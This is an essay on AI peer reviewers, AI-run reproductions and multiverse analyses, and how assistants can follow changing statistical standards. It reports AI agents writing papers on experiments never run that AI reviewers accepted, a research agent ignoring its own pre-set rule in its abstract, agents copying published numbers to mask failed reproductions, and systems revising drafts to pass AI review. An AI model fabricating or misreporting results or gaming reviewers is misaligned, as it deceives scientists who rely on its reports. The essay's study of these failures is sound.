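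The break-even point here is 25%. It rises if some teams simply repeat the AI's answer. If a share s of the papers do this, and a share q of the remaining teams get the right answer, correct papers form the majority only when

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

With q at 80% and r at 50%, the limit is about 17%. In the model, a correct dissenting paper is no more persuasive to the AI than an incorrect one. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since good evidence should persuade a capable reviewer more often than bad evidence does.

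### Writing for an AI reviewer

Research systems can also use AI reviewers to improve their own papers. The first version of The AI Scientist (2024) scored its manuscripts through simulated peer review, and the latest version (2026) still reviews what it writes.

A reviewer with 66% accuracy is a weak filter for this purpose. Suppose ten out of 100 drafts are good enough for the conference and the rest are not, and the reviewer judges 66% of each group correctly. It would pass about seven good drafts and 31 bad ones. A system that kept whatever passed would keep mostly bad papers, and one that also rewrote the failures until they passed would do worse.

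*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an experiment called BadScientist in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place. Some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some of the reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

Reviewers that can inspect the work itself are harder to fool. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five projects in which an AI reviewer reran the code behind each draft. It reproduced all the numbers, and its main criticisms concerned their interpretation. In one project, scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data. The research agent had written a rule for qualifying such results before it saw them, but ignored the rule in its abstract. The research agents fully adopted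 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. But the reviewer didn't check the final versions, so it's unclear how well the revisions fixed the problems.

Liu and colleagues also model how authors and reviewers could push each other towards shallow work. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to be accepted, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial reading. If x is the share of authors aiming at acceptance and y is the share of superficial reviews, then

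- an author gains α + βy by aiming at acceptance, and
- a reviewer gains γ + κx by reading superficially, because cheap papers add to the workload.

Suppose authors gain from aiming at acceptance once 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers gain from reviewing superficially once 50% of authors aim at acceptance. A community above both thresholds moves towards shallow research and reviewing, while one below both moves towards exploration and careful reading. The same rules can therefore sustain either outcome, and paying reviewers for careful work for a few years could have a permanent effect. These thresholds are invented, and Liu and colleagues don't forecast that any real conference will end up with shallow research and reviewing.

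### How good are the reviews?

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations, and it reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under a dollar each.

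Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about the reviews. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). On the other three criteria, they rated the AI reviews as focusing more on minor issues, containing more technical errors and giving slightly more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgement of novelty and significance. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinions of AI may have affected the ratings.

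King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, hid that information and chose stronger human competition. They took 124 drafts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews before an author submits to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts under the same instructions, and King and Worthington compared the results in several ways:

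- GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, ranked the two reviews of each draft overall and on seven separate characteristics, and also rated each review.
- Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose between pairs.
- A further check compared the reviews' claims with the manuscript and looked for invented sources.

In the comparison reported in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), AI reviews did better than human reviews on every measure. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, and the editors chose it in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews, and no invented sources. They still did better when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

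Other comparisons are less one-sided. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, scientists judged each point in a review separately, and the older GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite *AI as a peer reviewer*, a blinded study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

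AI reviewers seem to have done much worse in Hamroun's study, also from October 2026. Four models reviewed 200 articles that journals had already published, and recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews. Their detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

Both results can be right, because King and Worthington compared AI reviews with human ones, while Hamroun compared them with a list of known flaws. Human reviewers also do badly against such a list. In one of two trials described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested both general-purpose models and commercial review tools.

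| Reviewers | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| 203 people | about 33% |
| 522 people | 29% |
| Four AI models (Hamroun) | 17% to 60.5% |
| One AI prompt (Biswas and colleagues) | 43% |
| The full AAAI-26 system (Biswas and colleagues) | 64% |
| Several AI systems (Litvak) | 30% to 71% separately, 93% combined |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. But a review could clearly be better than most human reviews and still miss half the errors in a paper.

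The high rate of rejections and major revisions doesn't contradict King and Worthington either. The Harvard service told its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular standard. A long list of real faults is very useful to an author, but almost any published paper has enough faults to fill one, so a model that bases its verdict on the list may reject nearly everything.

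The seven errors that nobody found in Litvak's test were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. These omissions matter most for reform because many of the replication reforms are rules about what a paper must report, and a reviewer can't enforce them without noticing that something is missing.

### Do AI reviewers recognise new ideas?

Liu and colleagues summarise the most direct recent evidence, a study by Machado (2026) of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to choose proposals that people rated as more novel, but GPT-4o showed no such preference. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a proposal gives a reviewer less information than a finished paper.

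In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models released in 2026 reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a leading machine-learning conference, before the conference had made its decisions. The Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards raised novelty as a weakness in 46% to 83% of their reviews. Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, and the GPT and Gemini models in 0% to 21%. The models therefore differ greatly in how much attention they pay to novelty, but these counts don't show which models can recognise it, because a reviewer may complain that a paper isn't new after failing to see what is new about it.

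Guo also gave the models papers that had won awards at major conferences. Four of the models reviewed the same 12 winners without recognising them, and all four rated the same six below acceptance. Two GPT models ranked the winners no higher than ordinary submissions, though Gemini 4 Argon ranked them clearly higher. This evidence is indirect because committees give awards for many reasons besides novelty. Neither study tests unfamiliar methods separately. A separate test could use two versions of the same study, one with the field's usual method and the other with an equally sound but rare one.

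Models also have trouble judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would nearly always score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so there is no sign that this ability is improving along with the models' other skills.

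Models may be too lenient with proposals, even though Hamroun's were harsh on finished articles. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement, cites evidence that models are strongly biased towards approving a proposal when asked whether it is sound.

### Human reviewers and new rules

Human reviewers resist unorthodox work too. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Human reviewers also disagree a great deal with each other. At ICLR 2027, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On a sample of 99 papers, Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5's rankings matched the average of two human reviewers better than a third human's ratings did (correlations of 0.44 and 0.23), though the margin of error just includes a difference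 of zero.

Disagreement among reviewers can help unorthodox researchers, because a paper that meets a hostile reviewer at one journal may find a sympathetic one at the next. If every journal used the same AI reviewer, the second journal would probably raise the same objections as the first.

Reviews are already becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the problems that pairs of reviewers raised about the same ICLR paper. On average, the share of the shorter list that also appeared on the longer one rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than others, but the overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. This hasn't necessarily changed which papers are accepted. Gusev cites a randomised trial at another conference, ICML 2026, in which allowing reviewers to use AI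 barely changed scores or decisions. That trial may understate the effect of AI, since Guo notes that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the no-AI policy admitted using it anyway.

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can adopt a new rule quickly. In the trial with 522 human reviewers, short training packages produced only modest improvements. A psychology journal could tell an AI reviewer to look for a justification of the sample size and compare each paper with its preregistered plan, and it would be checking every submission this way by the next day. The AAAI-26 results suggest that specific instructions help. The system with separate stages for different kinds of error found 64% of planted errors, while a system using a single general prompt found 43%.

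Instructions about overall strictness work less well. Guo told two versions of Claude Opus that the conference accepted about 30% of submissions, and asked them to rate roughly the top 30% as acceptable. Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers as acceptable, and Opus 5.5 rated 12% as acceptable.

The difference between the versions was also large without that instruction. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 62% as acceptable, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 10% that way, and no paper moved up. Two versions of Gemini differed by a similar amount, 53 percentage points. A conference that updated its model and kept the same cut-off would have become far stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

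Guo traced part of the change to the criticisms themselves. With all scores removed, replacing the older Opus version's comments with the newer version's lowered the share of acceptable ratings by 35 percentage points. The versions agreed much more about which papers were best than about raw ratings. Of 56 papers, they made the same decision on about 46 when each version chose its own top 30%, but on only 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. A journal could therefore keep its standard steadier by using rankings, or by checking each new version against recent human decisions. Without such a check, the standard seems more likely to change every few months than to become permanently entrenched.

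Some of these changes are easy to miss. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that the newest models draw many of their major criticisms from appendices, which hold supporting details and optional experiments. Gusev reports that the share of weaknesses drawn from appendices in sampled ICLR reviews rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in a year. No conference decided to give optional experiments this much weight. Authors might respond by leaving these experiments out, and readers would then see less of the work.

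### Advice and decisions

Turner thinks that AI may now be able to do much of the work of helping authors improve a paper, but that an accountable person should decide what to publish. Turner mentions the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. As advice, the review left Bloom free to run the studies, explain why they were unnecessary, or ignore the suggestion. If the journal had simply followed Claude's recommendation, it would have rejected his paper.

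AI reviews can influence decisions even when they are only advisory. Only 13.8% of the AAAI-26 committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but on a large committee that share could affect many borderline papers. Reviewers who ask a chatbot for a list of weaknesses may also copy its priorities into reviews they submit as their own.

King and Worthington suggest one way to combine the two roles. A journal would publish its official review prompt, and authors would use it to revise their papers before submitting. They would send in the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would also see a second AI review, from a private prompt, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases.

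With a public prompt, authors can write for the AI reviewer, much as The AI Scientist can. The private prompt offers some protection, but less if both prompts go to the same model, which may miss the same problems with either one. The letter is more promising for a field whose standards are changing. In it, a psychologist who measured each person before and after the writing exercise could explain why she needed fewer than 64 people per group. An editor who kept receiving the same well-argued objection would have a reason to change the prompt.

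## Can AI help a community discover that a standard is bad?

Well-argued letters might persuade one editor to change a prompt, but whole fields have usually needed data before changing a standard, and collecting it was slow. Psychologists needed 270 contributors to repeat 100 studies. Geneticists studied candidate genes for well over a decade before anyone had enough DNA samples to show that the method had failed. If AI agents can do some of this work in days, a field could learn much sooner that one of its rules lets bad findings through.

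AI should help most with standards whose failures show up in existing data, because an agent can rerun an old analysis, try alternatives to it and compare thousands of papers without waiting for new data. It speeds up new experiments less, since a psychologist repeating the writing exercise still has to find new participants and wait a week for their second questionnaire.

### Rerunning published studies

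People reproduce studies slowly. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams spent two years checking 64 articles from one journal. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the articles' final datasets, but only 28% when they started from the raw data.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, put the average cost of reproducing a study from a top economics journal at about $365. In 2024 they ran a randomised trial to see whether AI could help. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce published results, look for coding errors and suggest further checks. Teams that worked without AI had a success rate of 94%, and teams that used ChatGPT however they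 liked had a rate of 91%. The remaining teams, which had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves, had a rate of 37%.

The teams without AI also found more major errors, an average of 1.7 compared with 0.7 for the teams that used ChatGPT as a helper. The p-value for this difference is 0.049 unadjusted and 0.006 after adjusting for factors such as the event and the team's experience.

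ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the time, and people had to transfer files and error messages to and from it by hand. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models, but these have done much better in other tests. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers and lets agents rerun the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues) set a harder task, giving agents only the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers. Holtdirk and colleagues tested more recent models on 180 studies. The newest model in the table is from a paper in a different field, *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026).

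| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 37% of AI-led teams reproduced the results |
| Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% of tasks correct |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 62% of tasks correct |
| Kohler and colleagues | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 | Same sign as the original for 78% to 91% of estimates |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 | Same conclusion in 80% to 83% of studies, nearly the same effect size in 24% to 34% |
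| *Reimagining computational quantum research* | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 93% of a cleaned-up dataset reproduced |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. An agent that guessed "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs in Kohler and colleagues' papers. SocSci-Repro-Bench contains only results that its makers could reproduce, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible, but Claude Code's success rate on them fell to 63% when it had the published paper to copy from. An agent that copies published results will hide the reproduction failures that a reformer is looking for.

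Close agreement with the original study can also be a warning sign. On 82 studies, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, while human reanalysts reached it 83% of the time. Claude's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts'. Claude was given the paper and told to test its claim, so it may have followed the paper more closely than an independent analyst would.

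### What the reruns revealed

Scientists generally expect a methods section to explain how to repeat an analysis. Agents have now tested that expectation on a fair number of papers, and it often fails. Kohler and colleagues found that when agents' results differed from the original, the most common cause was an incomplete or incorrect description of the analysis in the paper. One paper, for instance, didn't explain that 200 stood for the Democrats in its data, and an agent guessed 100.

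*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a well-known study of immigration and social policy. Agents given the methods but not the code usually got the direction and significance of the published estimates right, but almost never the exact numbers. Four decisions about preparing the data appeared in neither the original paper nor its supplement. Once the agents had the code, they reproduced every estimate. A journal editor could act on this evidence by requiring authors to share their code.

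AI can also test whether a reform worked. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) had Claude direct reruns of 384 papers from three leading political science journals, while ordinary programs did the calculations. The share of fully reproducible papers rose from 30% before the journals adopted transparency rules to 80% afterwards. The journals adopted their rules in different years, so a general trend is less likely to explain the whole rise.

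Among papers whose materials were available, 94% were fully reproducible, whatever their age. So the rules seem to have worked mostly by getting authors to share their files. This finding could help a field decide whether to fund archives or training in writing better code.

The largest of these projects covers the archives of five economics journals. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a wrong digit in an appendix, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of the articles are wrong. Someone has to sort the serious problems from the trivial ones, which would take one economist almost two years at an hour per article.

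### A multiverse for $56

A multiverse analysis can show whether a result depends on the choice of analysis, which reproducing the result can't. Until recently, though, few researchers had the resources for a large one. The finance study with 164 human teams, which served a similar purpose, took the equivalent of about 27 years of work.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a cheaper version from what they had learned by watching 150 agents analyse the same data. It works in stages, and no agent checks its own work:

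1. One agent reproduces the published result.
2. A second lists every choice the researchers could have made, typically 140 to 270 options per paper.
3. A third throws out the indefensible options and decides how to calculate the p-values, before anyone has seen a result.
4. A fourth runs the remaining combinations, and a fifth checks its code.

They tried this on ten studies from a leading management journal. The 1,755 analyses had a median cost of $56 per paper and took about three hours per paper. For nine of the ten papers, most of the alternative analyses found an effect in the published direction. Statistical significance held up much less well. For the papers' primary results, the share of analyses with both the published direction and a p-value below 0.05 ranged from 0% to 78%, and it was below 20% in six papers.

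The findings also count against the common practice in which authors choose a few extra analyses themselves and report that the result is "robust". In five of the ten papers, that claim did not hold up in the paper's own data. Ten papers are too few to condemn the practice across a field, especially since Gao and Xiao chose only five of them at random. But checking a paper costs $56, so a journal could check its last hundred for $5,600.

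One reason for the low survival rates is that the agents applied recent statistical advice to older papers. In one paper, the authors had calculated their uncertainty as if small units were independent, although the change they studied had reached whole groups at once. With this corrected, only 3% of the analyses supported the conclusion. In three papers, the checking agent rated the authors' main choice as invalid. Someone who rejects the agent's criteria can therefore reject its verdict, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automatic verdicts.

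### What should a reader conclude from 50%?

In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code to run a multiverse analysis on one of her papers. It quickly ran the analysis, then summarized the results by counting how many analyses were significant. Hullman objects that this number has no clear meaning, because the analyses aren't a random sample of anything.

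For example, suppose that of the psychologist's 16 analyses, all eight with her first anxiety questionnaire are significant and none of the eight with her second are. The survival rate is 50%. If she had also used a third questionnaire that closely resembled the first, there would be 24 analyses, and 16 of them would be significant. The rate would rise to 67%, although she would have learned almost nothing new about the exercise.

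Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts each analysis once, however similar it is to the others. I would put more weight on their finding about which choice matters most in each paper. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and 2% of those that used an alternative. Researchers can sensibly argue about which definition is better. For the psychologist, the equivalent question is why the two questionnaires disagree, and she might answer it by reading them.

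People are not much better than agents at turning many results into one conclusion. In a study cited by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 73 human teams tested the same hypothesis. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Hullman also worries that if every journal starts running these checks, authors would learn to write papers that pass, and communities might confuse "what can be stress-tested with what is worth knowing". A bold but fragile idea would fare worse than a dull, sturdy one. But she expects reforms themselves to become much easier to test. In the past, a persuasive reformer could win support for a new rule without proving that it worked.

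### Registering a study before the model exists

Evidence that a standard is bad must itself meet some standard, and studies that AI systems run often don't. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-generated papers they examined.

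Preregistration is the obvious safeguard, but it needs some changes. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on an irrelevant number seen just before. The versions differed in details such as the model, the wording of the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Experimenters can rarely afford to run many versions with people, but each version costs pennies with AI agents.

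In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the settings and a rule for handling refused answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Readers have to take that last item on trust, because someone can run an AI experiment in ten minutes, like the result, and then register the plan as if they hadn't run it yet.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, found a way around this. Suppose the psychologist wants a language model to rate how anxious each participant's writing sounds. She can develop her prompt on today's models, then register it with a list of acceptable kinds of model, and run the real analysis on the first such model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when she registered the prompt, she can't have tuned the prompt to it.

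This works only if a prompt that produces a false result on one model tends to fail on the next. To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged which peer reviews were AI-written, though all were from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models judged whether people had eaten less on the second of two ordinary days, though on average they had not. Across 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the analysis, about 73% of the false results disappeared on the next model. Thomas and colleagues then ran their own preregistered experiment, in which six of seven false results disappeared.

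About a quarter of the false results still got through, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that a result is true. The method also can't help if all the models share a bias. If every model rates short sentences as calm, and the exercise teaches people to write short sentences, the next model will also mistake short sentences for calm.

Another proposal is to require adversarial experiments, which try to make a claim fail. One of Gao and Xiao's ten papers shows why this is worthwhile. Its conclusion survived in 91 of 192 analyses, a better record than most. But when the agents ran a placebo test, looking for the effect where it could not yet have occurred, only one of the 91 passed. Agents can also get adversarial tests wrong. In another paper, an agent designed a placebo test that the real effect would have contaminated, and the checking agent caught the problem.

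### Exposing a bad rule and proposing a better one

AI systems are getting very good at finding mistakes of a known kind. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of errors these systems detect in studies that evaluate government policies. The best systems found about 30% in early 2025. In July 2026, one found 99% in the simplest version of the test, where each paper contained a single error.

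The test uses a list of recognised types of error, so even a perfect score would not be evidence about errors that aren't on the list. In 2003, a candidate-gene study with correct code and a p-value of 0.03 would probably have passed a test like this, even though the rule that 0.03 was good enough was flawed.

A model would hardly have needed to invent a better rule in order to suggest one. The geneticists Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas set out the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in 1996, about ten years before their field adopted it. In psychology, Jacob Cohen reported in 1962 that typical studies had a slightly less than even chance of detecting a medium effect, and most psychologists carried on as before. In both fields, a good idea was in print long before there was enough evidence to make people act on it.

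An AI system could therefore be useful without being very original. It could search old journals for proposals that nobody took up, then test them on newer data. When a field agrees on what a threshold should achieve, it could also calculate a new one by simulation, as Cheruiyot and colleagues did for rare genetic variants. It is harder to help with a change like the one Hartley and Le Sage wanted, which let scientists propose hidden causes at all, because there was no agreed target to calculate from.

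### A model that has never heard of Einstein

Current models are difficult to test for this kind of originality because their training data covers what happened next. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a certain date. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes an ambitious version suggested by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He proposes training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

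Nobody has reported a model that passes the test. The models built so far are small, partly because far less text survives from before 1911 than is on the internet today. Researchers led from the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on text with cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. Talkie could write some very short programs in Python, a programming language that appeared in 1991, after it was shown a few examples.

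Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's test with a small model trained on text from before 1900. When he described the results of landmark experiments to it, its answers sometimes included the suggestion that light comes in definite amounts of energy, an idea that led to quantum physics. But the model couldn't develop the idea. Hla also already knew which experiments were important, and choosing the right observations is a large part of making a discovery.

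Later knowledge also leaks into these models easily. A book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and a scanned newspaper may be labeled with the wrong date.

If a model did pass, physicists could check its theory against the slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured before 1911, and the bending of starlight, which they measured in 1919. A proposed standard is harder to grade. One could ask a model trained on text up to 2003 how geneticists should judge their findings, and give it credit for recommending what they later adopted. But a model could also do well by predicting academic fashion, and it would get credit for recommending a bad rule if the community had adopted one.

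A better test would ask the 2003 model to write a rule for accepting claims about genes and disease, and judge the rule by its results. The model would be told that the rule should find as many real links as possible while keeping false ones below 5%. Researchers would apply the rule to the studies of the time and compare the accepted claims with what much larger studies found later. They would also have to compare the rule with the best ones published by 2003, since the training text would include Risch and Merikangas. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it looks quite feasible because there is far more text from before 2003 than from before 1911.

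### How bad is a false alarm?

Even that test needs someone to choose the 5%. Take the psychologist's field again, with 64 people per group and one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 prevents 45 false alarms for every 1,100 hypotheses tested, but it also misses 31 more real effects. The stricter threshold is better only if a false alarm does at least

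31 / 45 ≈ 0.69

times as much harm as a missed effect. More data would make the 31 and the 45 more accurate, but they wouldn't tell psychologists how to compare the two harms.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but no amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question. In Rudner's example, we would want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

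Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply in 1956. He denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The psychologist could report a 70% probability that the exercise works. A school with a free afternoon might try it, while a clinic that would have to cut back on therapy to fit it in might not. No single threshold could serve both, which is a good reason to follow Jeffrey's advice. An assistant that followed it would never need to call a result significant.

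Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the claim that the probability is 70%. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a probability. Her main example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin more likely to look dangerous when it isn't, while leaving them out makes the opposite mistake more likely.

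The participants who wrote only a few lines are the same kind of borderline case for the psychologist. Gao and Xiao's checking agent found many more such cases, rating 624 of 1,857 options as questionable. Jeffrey's defenders can say that researchers should report these choices and show how the probability changes with each one, which is more or less a multiverse analysis. That helps when there are 16 analyses, but when there are thousands, someone has to decide which ones a reader will see.

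In Douglas's view, scientists can use their values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't count those values as evidence. The psychologist may reasonably ask for less proof that a harmless exercise works than that a risky drug does, but she shouldn't treat her hope that the exercise works, or her thesis deadline, as a reason to think that it does.

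## Can an assistant be built to follow a standard that changes?

Suppose the psychologist has run her study with 64 people per group. The writing group came out 0.39 standard deviations less anxious, with a p-value of 0.03, and she didn't preregister anything. She asks an assistant to write the sentence that reports this result. The right sentence depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the assistant should write |
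|---|---|
| The 0.05 threshold | The exercise significantly reduced anxiety (p = 0.03). |
| The 0.005 proposal | We found suggestive evidence that the exercise reduces anxiety (p = 0.03). |
| Estimates and intervals, without a verdict | The writing group scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.74). |
| A journal that separates planned from exploratory analyses | In an exploratory analysis, which we did not register in advance, the writing group scored lower on anxiety (p = 0.03). A registered study should test this. |

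The interval runs from almost no benefit to a very large one. If she picked this analysis out of 16 after seeing the data, the first three sentences all make the evidence sound better than it is. So whichever rule it follows, the assistant should ask how she chose the analysis before it writes anything.

To help an assistant keep up when the rule changes, a developer can retrain it, give it a written rule to look up, let it learn from scientists' reactions, or have it report under several rules at once.

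### Retraining on newer text

A developer can retrain the model on data that includes recent papers and guidelines. If this works, the model writes to the new standard without being told to. But training is expensive, the developer decides when it happens, and nobody can inspect the model to see which rule it has learned.

The best tests come from medicine, because clinical guidelines have dates. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a new guideline differs from an older one. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the one it replaced 15%. Models' accuracy declined gradually from older guidelines to the newest, instead of dropping at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidance appears less often in the training text. A model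 can therefore learn a reform poorly even when the reform came years before the cutoff.

The models were also less accurate about the past. Their accuracy on questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. An assistant needs to know the old rules too, at least so that it doesn't accuse a psychologist of misconduct for not registering her studies in 2008, when hardly anyone did.

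*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training models on explicit contrasts between old and revised cancer guidelines. In one example, a European guideline dropped a drug for bladder cancer after the drug lost US approval for that use. The paper also warns that a model may defend an outdated recommendation with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the mistake harder to notice. For scientific standards, a training pair could show the same p = 0.03 study written up before and after a journal changed its policy, with each version dated.

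### Looking the rule up

The developer can instead keep the standard in a document outside the model. Version 3 might read: "From 1 March 2026, label any analysis not registered before data collection as exploratory." The software adds the current version to the prompt whenever someone asks for a results section. Anyone can read such a rule, and changing it takes minutes. Someone with the authority to set the rule has to write it and keep it current, and the rule has to specify what the assistant should write. The American Statistical Association's six principles mostly don't specify this, which may be one reason pasting them into a prompt didn't help.

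Models usually follow a single clear document. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization revised its hepatitis B guideline. The test used five invented patients whose treatment differed between the old and new versions. Giving GPT-4 the new guideline raised its agreement with that guideline from 51% to 91%. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which used a German guideline on oral surgery, retrieval cut the rate of made-up content from 42% to 4%, though it improved accuracy mainly in weaker models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when a single source conflicted with what models had learned in training, four out of five models followed the source at least 94% of the time.

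Open-ended searching works less well. When Guan and colleagues gave two models search tools, accuracy changed by between −3 and +14 percentage points. In one failure, a model found the right guideline along with web pages that conflicted with it, and answered wrongly. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* lists the same kind of error in neurology, where systems merged older sources with the current guideline. An assistant searching for the statisticians' view of p-values would run into this problem too. Supplying one version of the standard, marked with its date, is safer than letting the assistant collect several and combine them.

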